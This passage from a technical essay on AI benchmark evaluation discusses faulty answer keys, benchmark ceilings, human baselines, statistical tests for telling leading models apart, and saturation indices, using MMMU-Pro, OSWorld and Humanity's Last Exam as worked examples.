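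If leaked test questions added a few points to a model's score, that would be enough to reorder the leaders on MMMU-Pro, where first and second place on Vals AI's leaderboard are less than a point apart, but it would explain little of the 27-point rise since GPT-4o. The effect could be larger in a particular commercial model, since its training data are secret. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised models' scores when they were given no images, so the models had evidently learned something about these tests, whether from leaked questions or from published training sets in the same style.

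## Where does the ceiling of a benchmark lie?

Leaked questions can raise scores, but wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and overly strict graders lower them, and the best models lose the most points.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions and the answer key is wrong for 60 of them. A perfect model is marked wrong on those 60 and scores 94%. A weaker model that answers the other 940 correctly and guesses at random on these 60 would match the wrong key about 15 times and score higher, at 95.5%. A score of 97% would take 30 matches, which random guessing almost never produces. A model that scores 97% has probably learned some of the wrong answers, perhaps from leaked copies of the test or from a website with the same mistake. It may also make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, such as failing to convert a unit.

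Ambiguous questions lower the ceiling less. If 60 questions each have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a perfect model should match the key on about half of them, which puts the ceiling near 97%.

Wrong answer keys also make progress near the top look smaller. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and neither of two models ever matches one. If the older model misses 40 of the other 940 questions and the newer one misses 20, they score 90% and 92%. The newer model makes half as many mistakes, but the number of answers marked wrong falls only from 100 to 80.

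Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, describes how faulty questions in a test of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents lower only the scores of strong systems, because weak systems get those questions wrong anyway. Zhang reviewed questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit, and changed 106 entries. One answer key gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct answer was −60.3%. Ten questions were about a document that was missing because the benchmark's files contained a different one under its name.

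At least 52 of the 106 faults would make a perfect system lose the point, so the original ceiling is about 95% or lower. If all 106 did, it would be 90%. Zhang searched where errors were likely, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. In about 95 more cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong.

### Correct answers that graders reject

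A model that identifies a jet's airline as "Air France" gets no credit if the answer key has "Airfrance". In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 37,000 rejected answers from six models on six benchmarks. They had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the key. People checked a sample of 570 and agreed with 97.6% of the answers the judge had accepted.

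| Benchmark | Rejected answers that were acceptable | Points the models lost |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA, text in photos | 28% to 48% | 7.5 to 10.8 |
| TextVQA, text in photos | 21% to 32% | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| DocVQA, scanned pages | 19% to 46% | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| ChartQA, machine-written questions | 0% to 4% | about 0 |

Most of the ChartQA answers are numbers, which leave little room for different wording. DocVQA's partial credit makes up for some of its strictness.

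The ceiling therefore depends partly on a model's style. Some models lost 3 points more than others on ST-VQA, while the smallest gap between adjacent models in the official ranking was 1.4 points. Even so, regrading swapped only one adjacent pair on TextVQA and one on DocVQA. The judge assumed every answer key was correct, so any points lost to wrong keys would add to these losses.

Zhang's revised benchmark also uses a language model as its grader. According to *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), the grading program for the Japanese offshoot of MMMU often couldn't find the answer in the long replies of recent reasoning models and then, like MMMU's, picked an option at random. The corrected version counts those replies as wrong.

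### How common are faulty questions?

In the classic audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They trained models to predict the labels and flagged items where a model confidently disagreed with the given label. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where workers checked only a random sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported the original label.

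The workers confirmed about half of the flagged items. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches. In the ImageNet validation set, 2,916 of 50,000 images (5.8%) had a faulty label. For 597 of those images, the workers found that both the original label and the suggested one applied.

Larger models matched the wrong ImageNet labels more often than smaller ones did, but did worse than the smaller ones on the same images once people had corrected the labels. The labeling mistakes followed patterns that a large model could learn. This is evidence that models can score higher than accuracy alone would allow, even without leaked questions.

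Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives a much larger figure, with rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% on MMLU's school maths to 42% on GSM8K. The rates come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which studied nine text benchmarks. Models that get one question right tend to get others right too, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspicious. Experts checked only the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, so the rates are not error rates for whole benchmarks.

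Stanford HAI also seems to have printed counts as percentages. Its chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%, but shares of a 50-question sample must be multiples of 2%. The highest share that Truong and colleagues report is 84%, or 42 of 50. The range is therefore probably 2 to 42 faulty questions out of the 50 most suspicious.

Across GSM8K, an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or having a wrong answer key, and the new check found 16 more, for a total of about 10%. The share is higher when counting grading faults as well. About 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, nearly all because of the grader, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

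### Audits of image benchmarks

For several popular image benchmarks, the available estimates of the ceiling come from a model's judgement. For *DatBench* (2026), a team at DatologyAI ran 27 small open models and picked out the questions that all of them missed, since these may be faulty or just very hard. GPT-5.2 then reviewed each question and its answer key, and removed those it considered ambiguous, wrongly keyed or too blurry to answer.

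| Benchmark | Questions | Missed by all 27 models | Removed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 (24.3%) |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 (17.2%) |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 59 | 48 (4.8%) |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 1,000 | 69 | 23 (2.3%) |
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 6 | 2 (under 0.1%) |

GPT-5.2 removed 420 MMMU-Pro questions, about 24% of the test, but a perfect model would not be marked wrong on all of them. If it were, the ceiling would be 76%, and the best models score 89% on the ten-option form. At that score they miss about 190 questions, so they must match the key on at least 230 of the 420.

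Most likely, GPT-5.2 rejected many sound questions. The DatologyAI team chose a strict rule and accepted that the judge might mistake specialised reasoning for a fault. The team also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones where it could, and questions are more often ambiguous without their options. Models that have learned wrong answer keys could explain some of the rest. But the method also misses faults, because a wrong key goes unnoticed if even one small model matches it.

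Yue and colleagues blamed faulty annotation for 2% of GPT-4V's errors on the original MMMU. GPT-4V missed about 44% of the questions, so those errors would be roughly 1% of the whole test. But the sample was small, and they were judging their own benchmark. This estimate doesn't settle where MMMU-Pro's ceiling lies, though the best scores suggest that it's above 90%.

Human reviewers found faults in 12.9% of 2,800 questions from *SAFIRE* (2026), which tests how well models understand pictures of fire and smoke. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark, although some of that gap may come from the choice of questions. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

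### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Hard exams are especially prone to wrong answer keys because few people can check them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several leading models, and a final decision by their own specialists. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 using proposals from two independent teams, and couldn't settle the other 689.

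In one method of speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. One faulty question was how often the second model would accept if the two were identical. The answer key had less than always, because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the second model would always accept.

Not all 1,143 repairs affect scores, because some corrected only the worked solution, which graders ignore. The model results give a better idea of how much the faults affected scores, though they cover only the questions without images. On that set, Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. These changed questions must therefore make up about 26% of the set, and GPT-5.2's gains of 10.0 and 38.0 points imply the same share.

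On these questions, models scored 8% to 20% with the old versions and 43% to 52% with the new ones, so they earned between a sixth and two fifths as many points on the old versions. If a perfect model lost the same share of points on the old versions, it would score about 78% to 84% on the original exam. By that estimate, Claude Fable 5.1's 60.9% on the full exam is about 17 to 23 points below the ceiling, rather than 39.

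The estimate could be too high or too low. It treats the 689 unsettled questions as sound, and some surely aren't. On the other hand, models' answers helped identify suspect questions, so some repairs may have moved the answer key towards what models tend to answer, although experts made the final decisions.

### A ceiling that moves

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OSWorld's tasks went through more than 400 hours of checks before release, yet the 2025 rebuild still took about ten people two months. In one task, the model had to double-space two paragraphs, and the scoring had to be changed to accept either treatment of the empty line between them. Other tasks had been labelled impossible but could be done with an add-on the benchmark's developers hadn't thought of.

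Epoch AI examined the benchmark after this rebuild, with one reviewer inspecting all 361 tasks and another rechecking a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. In one task, the answer key gave a median price of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task asked for rental cars on certain dates, but the scoring script also required a pick-up time of noon. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what a task meant. An instruction to align a text box to the right could refer to the box or to the words inside it.

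Errors in 10% of tasks suggest a ceiling of about 90%, and the best agent framework on Yutori's copy of the leaderboard already scores 90.2%. But errors can also raise a score when a script is too lenient. For example, one task is to zoom out "a little bit", and its script accepts any smaller zoom, even one that makes the spreadsheet unreadable.

The ceiling also changes over time. The makers have edited more than 10% of the instructions since the rebuild, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change or block automated visitors. Repairs can raise scores even if the models haven't improved, and a redesigned website can lower scores.

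### Why a human baseline is not a ceiling

People, like models, lose points to faulty questions and to their own mistakes. A model that makes fewer mistakes than people can score above them, up to the benchmark's ceiling.

MMMU's human scores range from 76.2% to 88.6%. Three students per subject each answered only the 30 questions in their own field. No one answered all 900 questions, so even the best score combines results from many students.

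Yue and colleagues call the three scores worst, medium (82.6%) and best. If they ranked the three students within each subject, luck could explain almost the whole range. The score of a student who averages 82.6% varies by about 7 points from one set of 30 questions to another. Among three such students, the highest score would average about 6 points above 82.6% and the lowest about 6 points below, a range of 76.7% to 88.5%. The true effect of luck is somewhat smaller, because some questions are easy for everyone. Still, a model's score isn't the best of three results in each subject, so the middle score is the fairer comparison.

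OSWorld's human baseline of about 72% also comes from college students. Half the tasks took them two minutes or less, but some took 15 minutes, and Epoch AI suspects that many of the slow ones involved learning an unfamiliar program such as the image editor GIMP. Ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation may explain some of the failures. People who use these programs every day would probably have done better.

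In 2025, XLANG Lab described the best system, which scored 60.8%, as having reached 84.4% of human capability. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% is now about 119% of human capability. The model completed more of these short tasks than one group of students did, and on a repaired version of the test, so the figure doesn't mean it is 19% better than people in general at using computers.

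A claim that a model is "above human level" should therefore specify which people it was compared with and under what conditions. On MMMU, it means the model outscored students who each answered questions in their own field. The comparison did not include experienced engineers or doctors. Models probably outscored any single person answering questions in all 30 subjects much earlier, because no student knows them all.

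## How can one tell that a benchmark no longer separates the leading models?

People who call a benchmark saturated can mean that models have reached the human baseline, that the top score is close to the maximum, or that the scores no longer show reliable differences between the leading models.

The human baseline is the least useful of these criteria. On OSWorld, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K2.6 by almost 13 points although both score above the human baseline, so the benchmark can still separate strong models above it. Akhtar and colleagues reject the human baseline for this reason and because many benchmarks have no baseline or an unreliable one.

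A score close to the maximum doesn't show that a benchmark has stopped separating the leading models. The highest achievable score is usually unknown, and high scores can still differ clearly. The gap between 98% and 99% could easily be luck on a test of 500 questions, where it amounts to five answers, but not on a test of 50,000, where it amounts to 500.

Researchers used the word "saturation" loosely for years. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and found that a large share quickly approached "near-saturation". Akhtar and colleagues point out that the study never defined saturation in numbers.

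Under one definition based on discriminative power, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

A better model can still pull ahead on a stagnated benchmark, which has sound questions that no model can answer, but a saturated benchmark has few such questions left. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the original ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design.

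Similar scores can also mean that a test is too small. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test for research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. The p-value was 0.243, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. The benchmark isn't saturated at scores near 20%, but it can't show which of the two models is better.

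### How large does a lead have to be?

The usual method comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a score *s* on *n* questions marked right or wrong,

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

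The top scores on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro leaderboard correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,730. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 1,568 correctly, or 90.64%, so its standard error is √(0.9064 × 0.0936 / 1,730) = 0.0070, or 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is 89.3% to 92.0%. Vals AI gives a rough standard error of 1 point for the whole leaderboard, which is about right for a model that scores 80%.

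The error in a lead is larger, because both scores are uncertain:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the gap between Fable 5.1 and second-placed Claude Opus 5 is √(0.70² + 0.72²) = 1.0 point. By the usual 5% standard, a lead is statistically significant only if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2 points. Fable 5.1's lead is 0.75 points. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

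A test needs even more questions to detect a small lead reliably. If one model is truly 2 points better than another, its measured lead will be above 2 points in some samples of questions and below it in others, so it will pass the 2-point threshold only about half the time. Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_A + V_B) / δ²

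The number of questions needed to detect a lead of d between two models is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / d², where V is s(1 − s) for a model with score s, 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Near 90%, V is 0.09 for both models, so detecting a 1-point lead takes 7.84 × 0.18 / 0.0001, or about 14,100 questions, which is about eight times the size of MMMU-Pro. With MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, the smallest true lead that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.9 points.

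As scores approach 100%, a benchmark becomes worse at separating models because the score gaps between them shrink faster than the standard error. On 1,730 questions, the standard error falls from 1.2 points at a score of 50% to 0.7 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. On the S-curve, a small difference in ability produces a score gap proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score, while the standard error is proportional to the square root of s(1 − s). Detecting the same difference in ability therefore takes about 2.8 times as many questions at 90% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

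Those figures are for a test with no correct guesses and a ceiling of 100%. If errors in the answer key lowered the ceiling to 92%, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 90% would need about 20 times as many questions as with a perfect key.

### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired test removes this shared effect by comparing the models on each question.

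The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of questions that only the first model got right, and *c* is the number that only the second got right. The lead is statistically significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84. The test leaves out questions that both models got right or both got wrong, because they add the same amount to each score. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version, which calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each disagreement, would give a split at least as uneven.

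Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 13 questions, so *b* − *c* is 13. This lead would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on no more than 37 questions, for example if Fable 5.1 alone got 25 right and Opus 5 alone got 12 right. Vals AI's leaderboard lists only total scores, so the actual number of disagreements is unknown. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the question scores of leading models typically have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At those values, the two models would disagree on roughly 90 to 210 questions, far too many for a 13-question lead to be significant.

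Fifth-placed Gemini 3.7 Flash is 29 questions, or 1.7 points, behind Fable 5.1. That gap is too small to be significant in an unpaired test, but a paired test would probably separate the two models. The gap would be significant in a paired test if they disagreed on at most about 200 questions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 or more between their results.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a shortcut for when only total scores are available. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the two models have equal scores, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their scores on individual questions. Wang's main examples are code and mathematics tests, so the rule is only a reasonable guess for questions about images.

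The table applies the formulas to two models near 90%, with a correlation of 0.5 for the paired columns.

| Questions | Lead that counts, unpaired | Lead that counts, paired | True lead detected 80% of the time, unpaired | True lead detected 80% of the time, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Chartography) | 8.3 points | 5.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| 361 (OSWorld-Verified) | 4.4 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,730 (MMMU-Pro) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
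| 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 14,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

### Small tests and related questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these formulas give poor estimates when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model completes all 100 tasks of a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which works better for scores near 0% or 100%, runs from 96.3% to 100%.

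Scores for a single subject or language have the same problem. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of them, their scores must differ by 34 points for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 1% significance level. The benchmark therefore doesn't rank systems by language. MMMU-Pro has fewer than 60 questions per subject on average, so it would take a very large gap to show that one leading model beats another in a subject such as pharmacy.

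Some multimodal benchmarks also have several questions about the same material. Video-MME, for example, has three for each video. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the 2,700 questions would give only as much information as 900 independent ones, and the standard error would be 1.7 times as large. Answers are less closely correlated in practice, but the effect can still be large. In Miller's data on two reading tests, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H.

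On a test that gives partial credit, such as DocVQA, s(1 − s) tends to overstate the error, so a tester should calculate the spread of the question scores directly.

### How much do repeated runs help?

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the error in a score comes from the particular run and some from the particular questions. Repeating the questions reduces only the error from the run. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, averaging two reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

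Repetition helps more when testers combine it with pairing. After studying more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that variation between runs usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of about 11 points to be told apart in a single unpaired run. Either pairing or averaging repeated runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

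On multimodal tests, the amount of run-to-run noise depends on the model. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a visual counting test, repeating each run three times gave a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so two single runs had to differ by 1.93 points for the gap to be distinguishable from noise. Kimi K3's scores varied most and GPT-6 Astra's least. On *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests the reading of engineering drawings, the standard deviation ranged from 0.31 to 3.03 points across eleven models.

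These figures cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, so they can show whether one model does better on this test, but not whether it would do better on a similar one.

Confusing those two issues produces misleading error bars. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models five times on each of 99 coding problems. Treating each model's 495 answers as answers to separate questions made the interval for predicting scores on new problems only about half as wide as it should have been. The same interval was about twice as wide as necessary for judging the models on those 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, only three pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were clearly different.

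Testers sometimes set the temperature to 0 to make answers more stable, but Miller advises against this. Lowering the temperature this way can change the score, and it can turn a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time into one it always gets right. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature tripled the part of the variance that repeated runs can't remove.

### When many models compete

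Vals AI's leaderboard has 93 entries, which makes 4,278 possible pairs. If each pair is tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, some of the apparent differences will be due to luck. Even the top five models form ten pairs. A simple correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the lead needed for statistical significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.5, Fable 5.1's lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash is 2.3 paired standard errors. That lead is significant if an analyst planned to compare only those two models, but not after testing all ten pairs.

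A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) bases a model's best possible rank on how many models are reliably better and its worst possible rank on how many are reliably worse. On MMMU-Pro, unpaired tests, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, put Fable 5.1 anywhere from first to sixth and Opus 5 anywhere from first to twelfth. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) treats the top of its leaderboard as a band with no strict order.

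The ranges also depend on what the analyst wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini studied 15 models on MMLU, a text benchmark with 57 subjects, using 100 versions of the prompt. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, each model had a clear rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, any of three models could be fourth. Similarly, a lead on MMMU-Pro might not extend beyond that benchmark's 30 subjects.

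Failing to find a difference between models doesn't prove that they are equal, because a small enough test would fail to separate almost any two. In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin too small to matter and checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. With this method, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the scores human judges gave to eight top models were all within 5 points of one another.

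On MMMU-Pro, the same method with a correlation of 0.5 gives a plausible range of −0.4 to 1.9 points for the true difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The data therefore show that the two models are within 2 points of each other, but not that they are within 1 point.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues combine the top scores and the size of a test into one number between 0 and 1. Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with that of the model in *k*-th place, normally the fifth. The calculation has four steps:

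n_eff = n^α

SE_Δ = √(s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s_k(1 − s_k) / n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s_k) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

The effective size of the test, n_eff, depends on a setting called α. With α = 1, n_eff equals the actual number of questions, and R is the lead measured in ordinary unpaired standard errors. S is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls as the gap grows, to 0.78 at R = 0.5, 0.37 at R = 1 and 0.02 at R = 2. Akhtar and colleagues label a benchmark's saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

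The default is α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions. With α = 1, the largest would have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost automatically.

On Vals AI's leaderboard, s₁ is 0.9064 (Fable 5.1) and s₅ is 0.8896 (Gemini 3.7 Flash), a gap of 0.0168. With the default α, the 1,730 questions count as √1,730, or about 42. SE_Δ is then √((0.0849 + 0.0982) / 41.6) = 0.066, R is 0.0168 / 0.066 = 0.25, and S is exp(−0.064) = 0.94. The other settings that Akhtar and colleagues tried give different results:

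| α | Effective number of questions | SE_Δ | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42.8 points | 0.04 | 0.998 | very high |
| 0.5 | 42 | 6.6 points | 0.25 | 0.94 | very high |
| 1 | 1,730 | 1.0 point | 1.63 | 0.07 | low |

The same five scores can therefore have a very high or a low saturation index. Yet even with α = 1, R is below 1.96, so an unpaired test doesn't separate first place from fifth. R reaches 1.96 only when S falls to 0.02, so a low saturation index doesn't mean that the test can separate the first and fifth models.

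### What is wrong with the index?

MMMU-Pro is not unusual. Akhtar and colleagues found that only 18.3% of their benchmarks kept the same label when α changed from 0.5 to 1, and 23.3% when it changed to 0. When they compared first place with third instead of fifth, 48.3% kept their label. The benchmarks' ranking was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and most label changes were to a neighbouring label.

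Akhtar and colleagues work through five text benchmarks with the default setting. Recalculating them with α = 1 shows how far the values can move:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MMMU-Pro at Vals AI | 1,730 | 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
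| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, but R was only 1.23 because the default counted the test's 2,500 questions as 50. That is below the 1.96 threshold, which would make the models statistically indistinguishable. With the real number of questions, R is 8.7, well above the threshold, so the test did separate them. The index is better suited to ranking benchmarks by how close their top scores are than to deciding whether two models differ.

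The table also shows that the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has a higher value than MATH-500, although its leading models scored about 79% and those on MATH-500 scored 98% to 99%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula uses the top score in place of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. They describe LiveBench as stagnated, but they had to look at the scores to reach that conclusion.

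How saturated a benchmark looks also depends on which five models are compared. Three of the top five on MMMU-Pro are from Anthropic and two are from Google. Two versions of one company's model are likely to score alike, so including both makes the benchmark look more saturated. If only each company's best model is counted, the top five are Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The gap between first and fifth grows to 2.6 points, and S falls to 0.86 with the default setting. With α = 1, R rises to 2.5, enough to separate first place from fifth without pairing.

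Another limitation is that Akhtar and colleagues left multimodal benchmarks out of their study of 60 tests, to isolate saturation related to language. Their arithmetic works for any right-or-wrong test, including MMMU-Pro. But they based the labels on the spread of values among text benchmarks, and nobody has checked whether the same boundaries make sense for images, video or computer use.

The index is more useful for following one benchmark over time with all the settings fixed. Among models released by the end of April 2025, the top five on MMMU-Pro ranged from 81.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 75.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking). The default index was 0.62 then and 0.94 in September 2026. With α = 1, R fell from 4.5 to 1.6 over the same period. Under both settings the leading models moved closer together, and with α = 1 the test easily separated first from fifth in April 2025.

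*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler measure, excluding a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the top and median models is below 0.05. MMMU-Pro would pass this test because its top score is 11 points above the median. But that gap is large mainly because the leaderboard keeps old and small models, so it is little help in judging whether the benchmark separates the leaders.

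*Benchmark^2* (2026) multiplies the relative spread of scores by the square root of the share of model pairs more than 2 points apart. For the top five on MMMU-Pro the result is zero, because no two of them are that far apart. A score based on all 93 entries would be higher. Like the index, both measures depend on which models an analyst includes, and neither accounts for the number of questions.

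### Was Vals AI right to stop?

Vals AI archived MMMU-Pro as saturated without publishing a rule for that decision. Its scores clearly support half of the definition, since the leading models are too close to rank. Whether they are also near the ceiling depends on how many of the 162 questions that Fable 5.1 missed a perfect model would get right. That number is about 24 if the ceiling is 92% and about 127 if it is 98%. With a 98% ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated.

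By September 2026, MMMU-Pro could no longer separate the best models, but it could still measure progress between generations. Fable 5.1 scored 3.1 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in November 2025, and a lead of about 2.1 points would have been enough to tell them apart.

Artificial Analysis was still running its ten-option version in late November 2026. The top three models on that version were also too close to separate, but the top score had risen by 7 points since February. That is a good reason to keep running it to follow progress.

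Once testing stops, later gains can also go unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have no score on Vals AI's version, so the leaderboard wouldn't show it if one of them could reach 95%. Such a score would show that the benchmark had only stagnated. Occasionally testing a new model would be cheap, since a full run costs at most about $415 at Fable 5.1's prices and token use.

Anyone looking at a leaderboard can check for saturation in a few steps:

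1. Check that every model had the same test setup, and set aside scores that suggest a failed run.
2. Calculate the standard error of the top score from the number of questions. A lead should be at least 2.8 times that figure when only totals are available, or about twice that figure under Wang's rule for paired answers.
3. If the tester publishes individual answers, use McNemar's test, and correct for the number of pairs.
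4. Compare the best model from each company, so that several versions of one model don't fill the top places.
5. Compare the current leader with the leader from a year earlier. If the gap is clear, the benchmark can still measure progress even if it can't rank the newest models.
6. Read a sample of the questions that all the leading models miss. If most are faulty, the benchmark is probably saturated. If most are sound, it has stagnated, and it is worth running again when a substantially better model appears.

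## Which questions still separate strong models?

A benchmark can rank two models only by the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, that was probably 90 to 210 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. The other 1,500 or more cost money to run but don't help show which model is better.

### What makes a question useful

Item discrimination measures how much more often strong models answer a question correctly than weak ones. A simple version subtracts the share of weak models that get it right from the share of strong models that do. In this invented example, models A and B are strong and C and D are weak:

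| Question | A | B | C | D | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | −0.5 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Score | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | |

Questions 1 and 5 affect every score equally, so dropping them would shorten the test by two fifths and leave the ranking unchanged. The gap between A and C would grow from 20 points to 33 but would still be one question. Question 4 is suspicious because only a weak model got it right, perhaps by a lucky guess or because the answer key is wrong. D would fall behind C without it.

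Question 3 has the highest possible discrimination, yet it can't separate A from B. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found this problem in the results of SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix 500 real software bugs. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks separated at least two systems. Among the top ten systems, all ten solved the same 285 tasks and none solved another 51, which left 164 that separated at least two of them. The top two systems solved 396 tasks each, and their results differed on only 36.

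The tasks that did not separate the top ten systems had higher average discrimination across all submissions than the 164 that did. They separated 2023 systems from 2025 systems very well, but not the 2025 systems from one another. On a smaller version of the benchmark, in which bug reports include images, 44% of the 301 tasks still separated the top ten.

### MMGist

To find useful questions, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) applied three filters in *MMGist* to 23,250 questions from 18 multimodal benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista.

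The first filter removed 9,465 questions (40.7% of the pool) that models could answer without the image. Five small or mid-sized models from different companies each answered every question eight times from the text alone. A question was removed if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. Without the images, the models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams.

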